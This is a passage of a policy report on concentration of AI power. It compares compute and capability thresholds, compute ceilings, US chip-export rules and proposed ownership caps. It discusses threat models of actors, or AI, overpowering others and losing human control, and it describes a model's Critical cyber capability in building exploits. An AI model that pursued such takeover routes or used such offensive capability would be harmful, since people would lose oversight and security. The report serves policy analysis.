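If the world's AI has a total strength below 100, even an actor who holds all of it would lose. If the total is far above 100, a narrow majority is enough to win. The last column assumes that the other AI holders don't help the victims, in which case a 10% share can be enough. To defeat a single country with a resistance of 5, an actor with 10% of the world's AI would need the total strength to be only 50. The model's weakest assumption is that strengths add up, which is roughly true of armies but not of pathogens.

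### Four cases

Actual cases exist for each combination of share and capability, although the one for high share and high capability does not involve AI.

| | Low absolute capability | High absolute capability |
|---|---|---|
| **High share** | OpenAI in 2023, probably with the only model above 10^25 operations | The United States from 1945 to 1949, with all the world's nuclear weapons |
| **Low share** | The company Mosaic in 2022, which claimed to match GPT-3's performance at a tenth of the training cost | North Korea, with about 50 of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads |

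A relative threshold would flag both cases in the top row, and an absolute threshold would flag both cases in the right-hand column. The two give different results for OpenAI in 2023, where the relative threshold gives a false alarm, and for North Korea, where it misses a real danger.

North Korea's government has 0.4% of the world's warheads. It could kill a great many people with them, but it cannot tell China or the United States what to do. It is therefore a poor example of extreme power concentration as Stead and Hobbs define it, which requires severely disempowering most people. A relative threshold is better at identifying actors who could dominate other powerful actors, and an absolute one is better at identifying those who could cause a catastrophe or overpower people with no comparable weapon.

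### What cheaper training does to each threshold

Training an AI model to any given standard gets cheaper over time because chips deliver more computation per dollar and better algorithms need less computation. Both raise what Pilz and colleagues call *compute efficiency*, the performance a developer gets for each dollar of training compute. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

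Pilz and colleagues distinguish two consequences. The *access effect* is that more actors can afford any given level of performance. The *performance effect* is that everyone, including the biggest spenders, gets better performance for the same money. Together they produce the pattern that Heim and colleagues describe, in which abilities spread while the biggest spenders stay ahead.

Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the price performance of AI chips doubles about every two years and that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard halves every nine months. Together, these trends make training about 3.6 times cheaper each year. Suppose a dangerous ability, which they call Capability X, costs $100 million to reach today, and every developer keeps its budget constant.

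| Developer's training budget | When it reaches Capability X | What the leader's $100 million buys by then, at today's prices |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Now | $100 million of training |
| $10 million | After 1.8 years | $1 billion |
| $1 million | After 3.6 years | $10 billion |
| $100,000 | After 5.4 years | $100 billion |

Shares of spending do not change in this example. The leader always spends a thousand times as much as the smallest developer, so a regulator who watched only shares would miss Capability X spreading from one company to thousands of people. An absolute threshold at Capability X would apply to the leader immediately, then to more developers every year until no regulator could keep track of them all. The 1.8 years before the second group reaches Capability X are the time available to prepare defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

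The example assumes that everyone benefits equally from better efficiency. Pilz and colleagues point out that the largest investors have increased their spending faster than others and may keep their best algorithms secret, which widens the gap. Publishing a model's parameters narrows it, because anyone can then use the model's capabilities immediately.

The importance of the leader's advantage also depends on the task. Classifiers that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement was worth almost nothing. At such a *performance ceiling*, followers catch up and the gap closes. But if a new ability appears suddenly at some level of performance, only the largest investors can use it at first, and Pilz and colleagues expect them to face less competition or even have "a full monopoly" until training gets cheaper. A threshold that combines relative share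 with absolute capability should therefore consider how long the monopoly lasts, because the first actor to cross an absolute threshold will always have 100% of the AI above it.

### Training compute thresholds in law

The best-known absolute threshold in law is the EU AI Act's 10^25 operations. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than this to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can argue that the model should not be classified as a systemic risk even though it exceeds the threshold.

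In the Act's preamble, the legislators justify the 10^25 figure by calling training compute a relevant approximation of a model's capabilities, and they ask for adjustments as algorithms and hardware improve. The figure is fixed, but it stands in for a relative standard that shifts as the best models improve. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

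American thresholds have mostly been higher. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's frontier AI law also uses 10^26, and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Since May 2026, OpenAI has had a separate document explaining how its safety practices match the Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026).

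A fixed compute threshold would miss more capable models as algorithms improve. If algorithms for language models improved as fast as those for image classifiers, matching GPT-4 three years after its release would take a sixteenth of the original compute, or about 6 × 10^23 operations, which is far below the European threshold. The threshold would also cover more and more models as training runs grow, including some that are ordinary by then. If the largest runs kept doubling in size about every six months, as they did after 2010, they would be 64 times larger after three years.

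Specialised models can fall below the compute threshold. Pilz and colleagues put the training compute of the protein predictor AlphaFold at 10^20 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the European threshold and a thousandth of Biden's lower threshold for biology. Heim and colleagues give a much higher figure, about a hundredth of GPT-4's compute, but that would still be below the European threshold. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar design tools could help people develop biological weapons. A threshold based on compute share would also miss such tools, since 10^20 operations is a negligible fraction of any large developer's capacity.

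Experts mostly accept these limits. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) questioned 166 specialists in autumn 2024. Some valued training compute because it is easy to measure and outsiders can verify it, while others thought developers could game it. They widely agreed that regulators should not use compute alone to decide whether a system poses an unacceptable risk. The survey did not directly ask whether thresholds were a good idea, which may have made them look more popular than they are.

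A good argument for using training compute as a first filter is that a regulator can use the number to decide which developers deserve a closer look, and then test what their models can do.

### Biological and cyber levels

The companies' own safety frameworks base their thresholds on dangerous abilities. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level could amplify existing ways of causing such harm, and one at the "Critical" level could introduce unprecedented ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) draws a similar distinction for chemical and biological weapons.

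| Level | What the AI can do | Stated reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Give people with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat | Attacks by non-state groups would become more likely and more frequent |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat without human help | Millions could die, with few safeguards available |
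| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Existing attacks could grow in scale and favour attackers over defenders |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal | One actor could hack military or industrial systems |
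| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use them | The weapons could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists for a well-funded team | Scarce expertise is now the main barrier to weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 |

OpenAI and Anthropic both compare a new model with a fixed point in the past. For its High biological level, OpenAI measures how much a model helps beyond the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's example for new weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These fixed baselines make the levels absolute. If the companies compared each new model with its current rivals, every company could add a little danger each year and truthfully report that its model was hardly more dangerous than the others.

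These levels are meant to prevent catastrophes that a user, someone who steals the model, or the model itself might cause. They would be just as useful, and arguably more so, if a hundred companies had equally strong models, so they are weak evidence about whether anyone has too much power.

### What happened when a model reached the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in a forthcoming model, Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model the company had placed at the Critical level.

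The evidence came from automated tests and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. On it, Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In the expert assessments, Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file.

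OpenAI's framework required it to halt development at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In practice, it delayed parts of the work and released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. OpenAI justified the release by saying that the safeguards worked. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Critical level therefore triggered extra precautions, and OpenAI both set the level and judged whether those precautions were enough.

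OpenAI's main precaution was to limit Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, which also made access less equal. In November it released a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI credits that model with helping to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of those flaws, 588 were previously unknown.

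Open access would have given criminals those attacks. Restricted access gave a company and its chosen customers an ability that almost nobody else had, although OpenAI says it reported 304 critical findings to Linux's maintainers. This is a drawback of absolute thresholds, because the more dangerous an ability is, the stronger the case for confining it to a few people, and the more power those few have over everyone else.

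### Anthropic's lead condition

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless measures kept the risks below acceptable levels. The commitment took no account of rivals, and the company replaced it in February 2026.

Its main reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. If Anthropic paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, reports a second reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Reaching a higher level would have triggered expensive precautions or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one.

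The old commitment was also less firm than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who pushed for the change, points out that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI has similarly allowed itself, since 2025, to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

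Under Anthropic's new policy, the company's obligations for a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate its own AI research, depend on its competitors.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
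- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.

Neither commitment applies if a competitor has a comparable model and weak precautions, though Anthropic has promised to strongly consider pausing even then. If it goes ahead largely because others pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

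This policy has the same form as the combined proposal, in which an absolute level of capability determines when relative position starts to matter. But Anthropic treats a lead as a reason it can be careful, while writers on power concentration treat a lead as the danger. Both views support restraining a developer at the same point, because a company that alone has automated research is both the most able to wait and the most threatening to others.

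They differ on what should happen next. Once a rival catches up, Anthropic's obligation to delay may end. The danger of one actor dominating would have fallen, but the danger of an accident or misuse would not. The test also leaves much room for doubt, because Anthropic needs "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, and competitors keep their best models private. A company that is unsure whether it leads has no duty under the first commitment.

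### Would an absolute level that activates a share limit work?

A regulator could apply the combined rule to everyone. Below a stated level of capability, only competition law would govern shares of compute or of the market. Above it, the regulator would limit how much of the most capable AI any one actor could control. This rule would not have applied to OpenAI's brief monopoly in 2023, though a threshold based only on share would have. The regulator also would not have to treat every company with a strong model as a potential dictator.

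Under the model with T and H, a single threshold seems too crude. At a total AI strength of 125, only an actor with 90% or more of it could overpower everyone else. At 500 the figure falls to 60%, and at 5,000 to 51%. The limit on shares should therefore tighten as AI improves, from near 100% toward 50%.

Timing is a more serious problem. An actor collects chips, data centres and contracts for years before its AI becomes dangerous, and a regulator could not redistribute them in the few weeks that a fast software intelligence explosion might allow. So the trigger would have to come well before the dangerous level, and someone would have to measure shares long before they mattered.

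Somebody would also have to decide when an actor had reached the level. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that a new model had crossed its research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like. It clarified the threshold in April and revised it again in July, conceding that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". If a company would lose its dominant position by crossing the level, it would have an even stronger reason to deny having done so. Outside testers would need access to unreleased models and the authority to announce the result.

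The combined rule also misses an actor who has 10% of the world's AI and uses it against people who have none. One example is the president who automates the army with AI that every country has. Such cases need a separate absolute threshold, based on whether the AI could overpower the people it might be used against.

People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want the industry to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and to raise the limits as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. These limits would compare AI with people instead of with rival AI, so they would apply to a company with a 10% share as well as to one with 90%. Altman and Brockman's main proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A lower perplexity usually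 means a more capable model, but nobody has worked out how low it must be before a model's owner could defeat a police force.

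## What limits on one actor's compute and training have been proposed?

Altman and Brockman would limit how capable AI may become. Most other proposals would limit compute, because officials can count chips more reliably than they can measure capability. A *ceiling* forbids anyone to train a model with more than a stated amount of compute. A *placement cap* restricts how many chips may go to particular countries. An *ownership cap* would stop any one actor from holding more than a stated share of the world's compute. Only an ownership cap is meant to prevent dominance, and explicit proposals for one are very rare.

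### Ceilings for everyone

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty that would ban all AI systems, civilian or military, trained with more than 10^24 operations and require governments to regulate those above 10^21. They argue that nobody should build AI as capable as people until the world is confident of controlling it. They treat compute as an imperfect stand-in for capability and expect dangerous systems to need less of it over time, so governments would review the limit every year.

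The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risk that people lose control of advanced AI, produced a more detailed draft two years later. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues also set the ceiling at 10^24 operations, and would require approval and monitoring for every training run above 10^22. They chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and they think setting it too high could be disastrous. Some openly published models already exceed it, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using these models but could not train new ones at that scale.

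The physicist Anthony Aguirre sets a much higher ceiling of 10^27 operations in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*. No developer had used that much when he wrote. He would also limit the speed of any AI system to 10^20 operations per second. He wants the ceiling to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and admits that it would probably not stop less extreme but still dangerous systems. For those he relies on strict legal liability and licensing.

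| Draft | Training banned above | Oversight begins at | Time 100,000 H100s would need to reach the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^24 operations | 10^21 | 3 hours |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 operations | 10^22 | 3 hours |
| Aguirre | 10^27 operations | 10^25 | 4 months |

The times are calculated with Aguirre's rough conversion of one H100 to 10^15 operations per second, assuming that the chips never slow down or stop.

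Scher and colleagues would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside facilities that inspectors monitor. Sixteen chips would need two years at full speed to reach 10^24 operations but only a week to reach 10^22, so someone with a small private cluster could still carry out runs that are supposed to need approval. Intelligence agencies and police would have to find the chips that companies already own, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world's stock.

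Better algorithms would make these limits less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. After three years at that rate, 16 chips could do in four weeks what would have taken them two years at the start. They therefore want to ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, though they think banning research is normally a bad idea. They think inspectors could enforce the ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Aguirre's plan does not include such a ban, and he accepts that a ceiling on compute might become less useful over time.

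A low ceiling would remove one advantage of owning the most chips, the ability to train larger models than smaller companies can. At 10^24 FLOP, a company with 1,000 H100s could train the largest permitted model in 12 days, and even a company with 5 million could not train a larger one. At Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27, the smaller company would need more than 30 years, so only large owners could train models near the limit.

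But a ceiling on training doesn't limit how many copies of a model someone can run. An owner of three quarters of the world's chips could still run three times as many copies of the best permitted model as everyone else combined. The ceiling would make that advantage smaller, since Scher and colleagues want to stop progress before AI can automate its own research.

In a separate policy paper, Miotti and Wasil suggested letting a multinational consortium work above the threshold, though their treaty draft doesn't mention this exemption. Whoever controlled the exempt project would have a legal monopoly on the world's strongest AI, which would make the ceiling much worse for anyone worried about dominance.

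Ceilings also have to come early. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the MIRI draft, assumes that existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous and would let people run them. Once somebody has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor even small clusters capable of running it, which the paper expects to be far harder than preventing the training. A month after the paper appeared, OpenAI rated Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity. The paper's assumption about existing systems is therefore already doubtful for cyberattacks, though not necessarily for the loss of control that most concerns MIRI.

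### The American cap on where chips may go

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the Commerce Department's export controls, issued detailed limits on where advanced AI chips could be placed. The preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) says that advanced AI could help people develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and run mass surveillance. It also cites a 2018 law stating that national security requires the United States to keep its lead in technology.

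BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) divided countries into groups. BIS would generally approve exports to 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and generally refuse them for China, Macau and the other countries under American arms embargoes. Each remaining country received an allocation for 2025 to 2027, and BIS would refuse licences once the country had used it up.

BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100s, or 16,000 TPP per chip, so limits set in TPP can be converted to H100s.

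| Limit in the Framework | TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments to one buyer in a year without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Basic allocation for one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,000 |
| The same, if its government gave the US enough assurances | Up to 1,580 million | Up to 99,000 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 317,000 |

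According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an approved company's chips did not count against the host country's allocation. A country could therefore fill its allocation and also host several approved companies with up to 317,000 chips each.

Companies based in the United States or an allied country could apply for a broader approval that covered data centres in most of the world. An approved company could put no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. BIS counted the chips of parent companies and subsidiaries together.

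Because these were percentages of a company's own compute, a bigger company could place more. Epoch AI estimates that Google had 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which would have let it put 350,000 in a single country outside the allied group, seven times that country's basic allocation. Doubling its stock in the United States would have let it put more chips abroad. The Framework limited where a dominant owner could put its chips, but not how dominant it could become. The requirement to keep half at home would also have helped preserve the American majority of the world's compute.

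BIS never enforced the rule. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but that month BIS told its officials not to enforce it and promised a formal repeal and a replacement (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). For the next eighteen months, exporters needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to companies based in China and other embargoed countries wherever those companies operated (Legal 500, *'AI Diffusion' 2.0*, 2026).

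The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that it formally repealed the Framework, including the approval scheme that had contained the percentage limits. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, though Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for qualifying customers based in the United States. The new rule is still provisional, and BIS is accepting comments until January 2027. It is meant to keep compute from China and does not limit how many chips an American company can own at home.

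### Has anyone proposed an ownership cap?

None of these treaty drafts or export rules limits the share of the world's compute that one owner may hold. The closest is the Framework's allocation for each approved company in each country, but that was a fixed quantity rather than a share, and it applied only abroad.

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also comes close to proposing a limit on one actor's compute. It would require companies to notify the government before a frontier training run, report large data centres, and share the results of safety tests. Companies that refused would be prevented from accumulating the chips needed for such a run, but a company that complied could go on buying chips until it had most of the world's supply.

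The gap probably reflects what each group fears. People who draft treaties against superintelligence mostly fear an AI that nobody controls, which would be as dangerous if a small company built it as if a large one did. Export officials want to preserve a national lead. Competition officials can act against mergers and misconduct but have no general power to limit a company's size.

If a government or treaty capped every company at 25% of the world's AI compute, the cap would affect only Google, which has about that share on current estimates. A 50% cap on every country would affect only the United States, which has about 75%. The United States could comply by moving a third of its compute abroad, or by adding none until the rest of the world had tripled its own.

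*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says it would be "senseless" to limit or deny compute to the domestic economy, but accepts that officials could use compute to pursue a few domestic goals, such as blocking malicious uses at the chip level. An ownership cap is less vulnerable to this criticism than a ceiling because it need not reduce total compute. If Google could not buy a chip, Microsoft or a university could buy it instead. But some data centres would go unbuilt, because the companies with the most money to build them would be at the cap.

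### Competition law and public compute

Competition authorities could already use the merger thresholds to stop one large cloud company from buying another, but not to stop it from ordering more chips from Nvidia. Courts can also break up a company that has broken the law. The US Supreme Court upheld the division of Standard Oil into 34 companies in 1911, and AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984 to settle a case. Judges have been more cautious recently. In 2025 the judge in the Google search case refused to make the company sell its Chrome browser and instead ordered it to share some search data with rivals. A similar order for compute might require the largest owner to rent chips to competitors on fair terms. The owner would keep its share of compute but be less able to deny others access. Such an order could come too late, because the one in the search case took almost five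 years and a software intelligence explosion might take months.

Governments could instead give more people access to compute. Heim and colleagues' possible interventions, as summarised in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance*, include allocating compute through grants and investing in publicly owned data centres. This helps researchers and small companies but barely changes the largest owner's share. If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and Google owns 5 million, a public programme with 100,000 new chips would lower Google's share from 25% to 24.9%. At the price Scher and colleagues give for 16 H100s, those chips would cost about $3 billion. Lowering Google's share to 20% would take 5 million new chips in other hands, which would cost about $156 billion, excluding buildings and electricity.

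*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that owners rarely share compute because chips are easy to meter and withhold. The paper describes an alternative in which members of a community train a model together, each using their own data and machines, so no member has to own a large cluster. Such a group would still have less total compute than a leading laboratory.

### Affiliates and rented chips

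A company at its ownership cap could get around it by having an affiliate buy the next data centre, or by renting one. The Framework addressed the simplest form of this by counting parents and subsidiaries together. Minority stakes are harder to handle. Microsoft owns a large minority stake in OpenAI, for example, and a regulator would have to decide whether to treat the two as one owner.

BIS has gone furthest in restricting rented compute, though only for customers from embargoed countries. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the new rule covers compute that customers get through an intermediary. The rule also adds together the chips in "linked data centers", which share workloads. Exporters are expected to find out who directly or indirectly owns a data centre's customers, and missing information counts as a warning sign that they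 must resolve.

A customer might still rent 700 H100s from each of 20 unconnected operators, getting 14,000 chips without crossing the threshold of about 750 at any of them. Aguirre points out that training a large model currently requires very fast connections between chips, so these scattered chips would be poor for training. They could still run thousands of AI workers. Renting this way would therefore do more to undermine an ownership cap, which is partly meant to limit how many AI workers one actor can run, than a ceiling on training. It would undermine both if developers learned to train large models across distant sites, which is why the plan in *The Closing Window* includes limits on research into distributed training.

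A domestic cap that counted rented chips would also face a legal obstacle. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority, apparently because it thought the bill was necessary. If its power to control rented chips abroad is uncertain, such a cap would almost certainly need a new law.

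### What would a cap cost?

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies this. Someone who considers the risk of extinction negligible would have little reason to accept a halt that might last decades.

An ownership cap would limit scale much less. A company with 25% of the world's chips would have about 5 million H100-equivalents. A single data centre the size of Colossus 1, with 300,000 H100-equivalents running at a third of full speed, could complete a training run of 10^27 operations in about four months. The cap would allow more than a dozen such centres.

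A company at the 25% cap could still grow. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so a company that held 25% throughout the year could have tripled its own compute. But it could not grow faster than the rest of the world, and its customers might have to wait or pay more if demand for its models rose faster than the world's supply of chips. Foreign competition is a weak objection to the cap at present, because an American company at the cap could own nearly five times as much compute as all Chinese companies together, which own just over 5% of the world's total.

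An ownership cap would have a greater downside if one company automated its research. Extra chips would then be far more useful to that company than to its rivals, and limiting it to 25% might delay medicines and other benefits as well as dominance. The cap is meant for that case, so anyone who supports one has to accept the possible delay.

### Power in the hands of the enforcer

Each of these limits gives someone the authority to count chips, inspect data centres or refuse sales. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that central control over compute could let established AI firms capture the regulator, suppress academic and open-source research, or help authoritarian governments. It adds that better engineering alone cannot remove these dangers. Heim and colleagues, who argue for governing compute, also concede that it could entrench authoritarian regimes.

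Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous. They expect that if a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people will control the most powerful technology in the world. A halt would give governments time to set up better institutions first. They also note that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They suggest preventing abuse through control by several countries, narrow legal powers and transparency.

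The reply is convincing about superintelligence but weaker about a ruler who wants to automate the police, because the agreement allows people to keep running existing models, which may be enough for mass surveillance. The draft would also put in charge an Executive Council that begins with only two members, the United States and China. Both would have given up the race, but they would jointly decide what AI everyone else could build.

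Aguirre proposes dividing control of the chips themselves. Makers could build chips that stop working unless they receive a new licence at regular intervals, and each licence could require signatures from several independent governors. But an arrangement that makes it hard to permit a forbidden training run also makes it easy to shut down a lawful one.

| Signatures needed to keep chips running | Governments needed to permit a forbidden run | Governments needed to shut off a country's chips |
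|---|---|---|
| 2 of 7 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 of 7 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 of 7 | 7 | 1 |

With only two governors, a system must require either one signature or both. If it requires both, either governor can switch off any country's chips by refusing to sign, and if it requires one, either can exempt itself by signing for itself. T20 Brasil, in a policy brief for the G20 group of large economies, recommends against any remote control of hardware without consensus. Poorer countries have the most reason to want this, since they own few chips and would have little say in who controls them remotely.

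An ownership cap would need less intrusive enforcement, because nobody would have to inspect what the chips were computing. Nvidia and a few other suppliers could report who bought their chips and refuse to deliver more to an owner at its limit. This would be milder than national control over how computing power is used, which Aguirre compares to nationalising computing power but considers safer than a merger between governments and the leading AI companies.

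A cap on one actor's compute would work well against companies but badly against the government that enforced it. An American president who merged the leading laboratories under emergency powers would also appoint the officials responsible for the cap. A court might stop the merger if a law applied the cap to the state itself. Otherwise only other countries could object, and they would need their own inspectors counting chips in American data centres to know that the cap had been broken.

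## Do the proposed lines agree, and are they arbitrary?

A 25% cap on compute ownership would restrain Google but not the government that enforced it, so who looks dangerous depends partly on the threshold chosen. Applying the main thresholds to the same five actors, three real and two invented, shows how much the results vary by threshold.

- Nvidia made 83% of the world's AI chip sales by value in early 2026.
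- Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than anyone else.
- The United States is home to five companies that together own 71% of it, by Epoch AI's count.
- An invented small laboratory has 2% of the world's compute and hardly any sales, but nobody else has automated AI research.
- An invented president of the United States has taken command of the five leading American laboratories, which use about 38% of the world's compute.

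| Line | Nvidia | Google | United States today | Small laboratory | United States, laboratories under state command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half or more of a market (competition law) | Yes | No | No | No | Probably, but the state enforces the law |
| Majority of compute | No | No | Yes, if a country is one actor | No | Yes, if a country is one actor |
| Decisive capability lead | No | No | No public sign | Perhaps | No public sign |
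| Sole automated research | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Independence from human cooperation | No | No | No | No | Not yet, but closest |
| Half of world output | No | No | No | No | No |
| Critical capability (OpenAI's highest level) | No | Not by owning chips | Yes, through OpenAI | Yes | Yes, through OpenAI |

None of the five actors crosses more than three of the seven lines. No actor crosses the lines for independence from human cooperation or half of world output. For each of the other five lines, at least one actor crosses it and at least one does not.

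### Why the verdicts differ

Only competition law flags Nvidia, because it counts sales, while the other thresholds concern what an actor can do with AI. None of the seven thresholds covers the power to decide who gets new chips, which gives Nvidia some influence over who owns compute. The world's stock of compute tripled in 2025, so two thirds of it was new at the end of that year. A designer that supplied 83% of the new compute would have chosen who got 55% of the whole stock. Nvidia's figure is probably lower than 55%, because its 83% is a share of sales by value. Nvidia also has little influence over Google, its largest potential customer, because Google designs the chips that provide three quarters of its own compute, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*

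Google owns the most compute, but it crosses none of the proposed lines. Its share is a quarter, well short of a majority, and Google doesn't use all of it to build frontier models. It also runs search and advertising on its chips and rents them to cloud customers. Epoch AI says it is quite unclear which of these uses is the largest, so a regulator could not tell how much compute Google directs towards its own most advanced AI.

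The United States falls on the same side of the majority line before and after the president takes command. If a country counts as one actor, the United States has a majority both times. If only chips under a single command count together, the largest share is Google's 25% before and the state's 38% after, and neither is a majority. Yet the takeover would alarm people who worry about concentrated power, because it would replace five managements that can refuse a government's demands with one that cannot. The line for independence from human cooperation comes closest to measuring this danger, but a president could take over the laboratories years before crossing it.

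The small laboratory crosses the research line, and also the capability line, because OpenAI's highest category includes fully automated AI research. It crosses none of the thresholds based on size. Whether those thresholds are wrong to exclude it depends on how good its software becomes before anyone else automates research. With 2% of the world's compute, it would need software 49 times better than everyone else's to match their combined effective compute. With a three-month head start and a first doubling that takes a month, its advantage would pass 49 to 1 in less than four months if *r*, the return on research, is 1.5, but would stop at 8 to 1 if *r* is 1. An advantage of 8 to 1 would be enough for a laboratory with 11% of the world's compute, about OpenAI's share, to match everyone else combined. The share of compute that is dangerous therefore depends on who has automated research.

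### When is a line more than a convention?

The best justification for a threshold is that something changes abruptly when an actor crosses it. Software progress has such a point at *r* = 1, the boundary between slowing down and speeding up. But the proposed threshold is the automation of research, so a laboratory with *r* at 0.7 could cross it without an explosion. A decisive lead might involve a separate abrupt change for each weapon, such as when the leader becomes able to find the last of a rival's missile submarines.

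*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes abrupt changes that give only a temporary advantage. Some harms mostly arise once a model can do a particular task, such as reliably reproducing a software vulnerability or guiding a novice through key steps in making a weapon, and further improvement may add little. But if hardware and algorithms keep improving, developers with fixed budgets will eventually reach the same level. The paper argues that a country under export controls would therefore catch up on such tasks even if its effective compute grew more slowly than the leader's.

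A leader's advantage in a race can grow by one measure and shrink by another. In an invented example, the leader's effective compute quadruples every year and the follower's doubles. Both start with models that fail a given task every time, and the failure rate halves each time effective compute quadruples.

| Years | Leader's advantage in effective compute | Leader's failure rate | Follower's failure rate |
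|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 50% | 71% |
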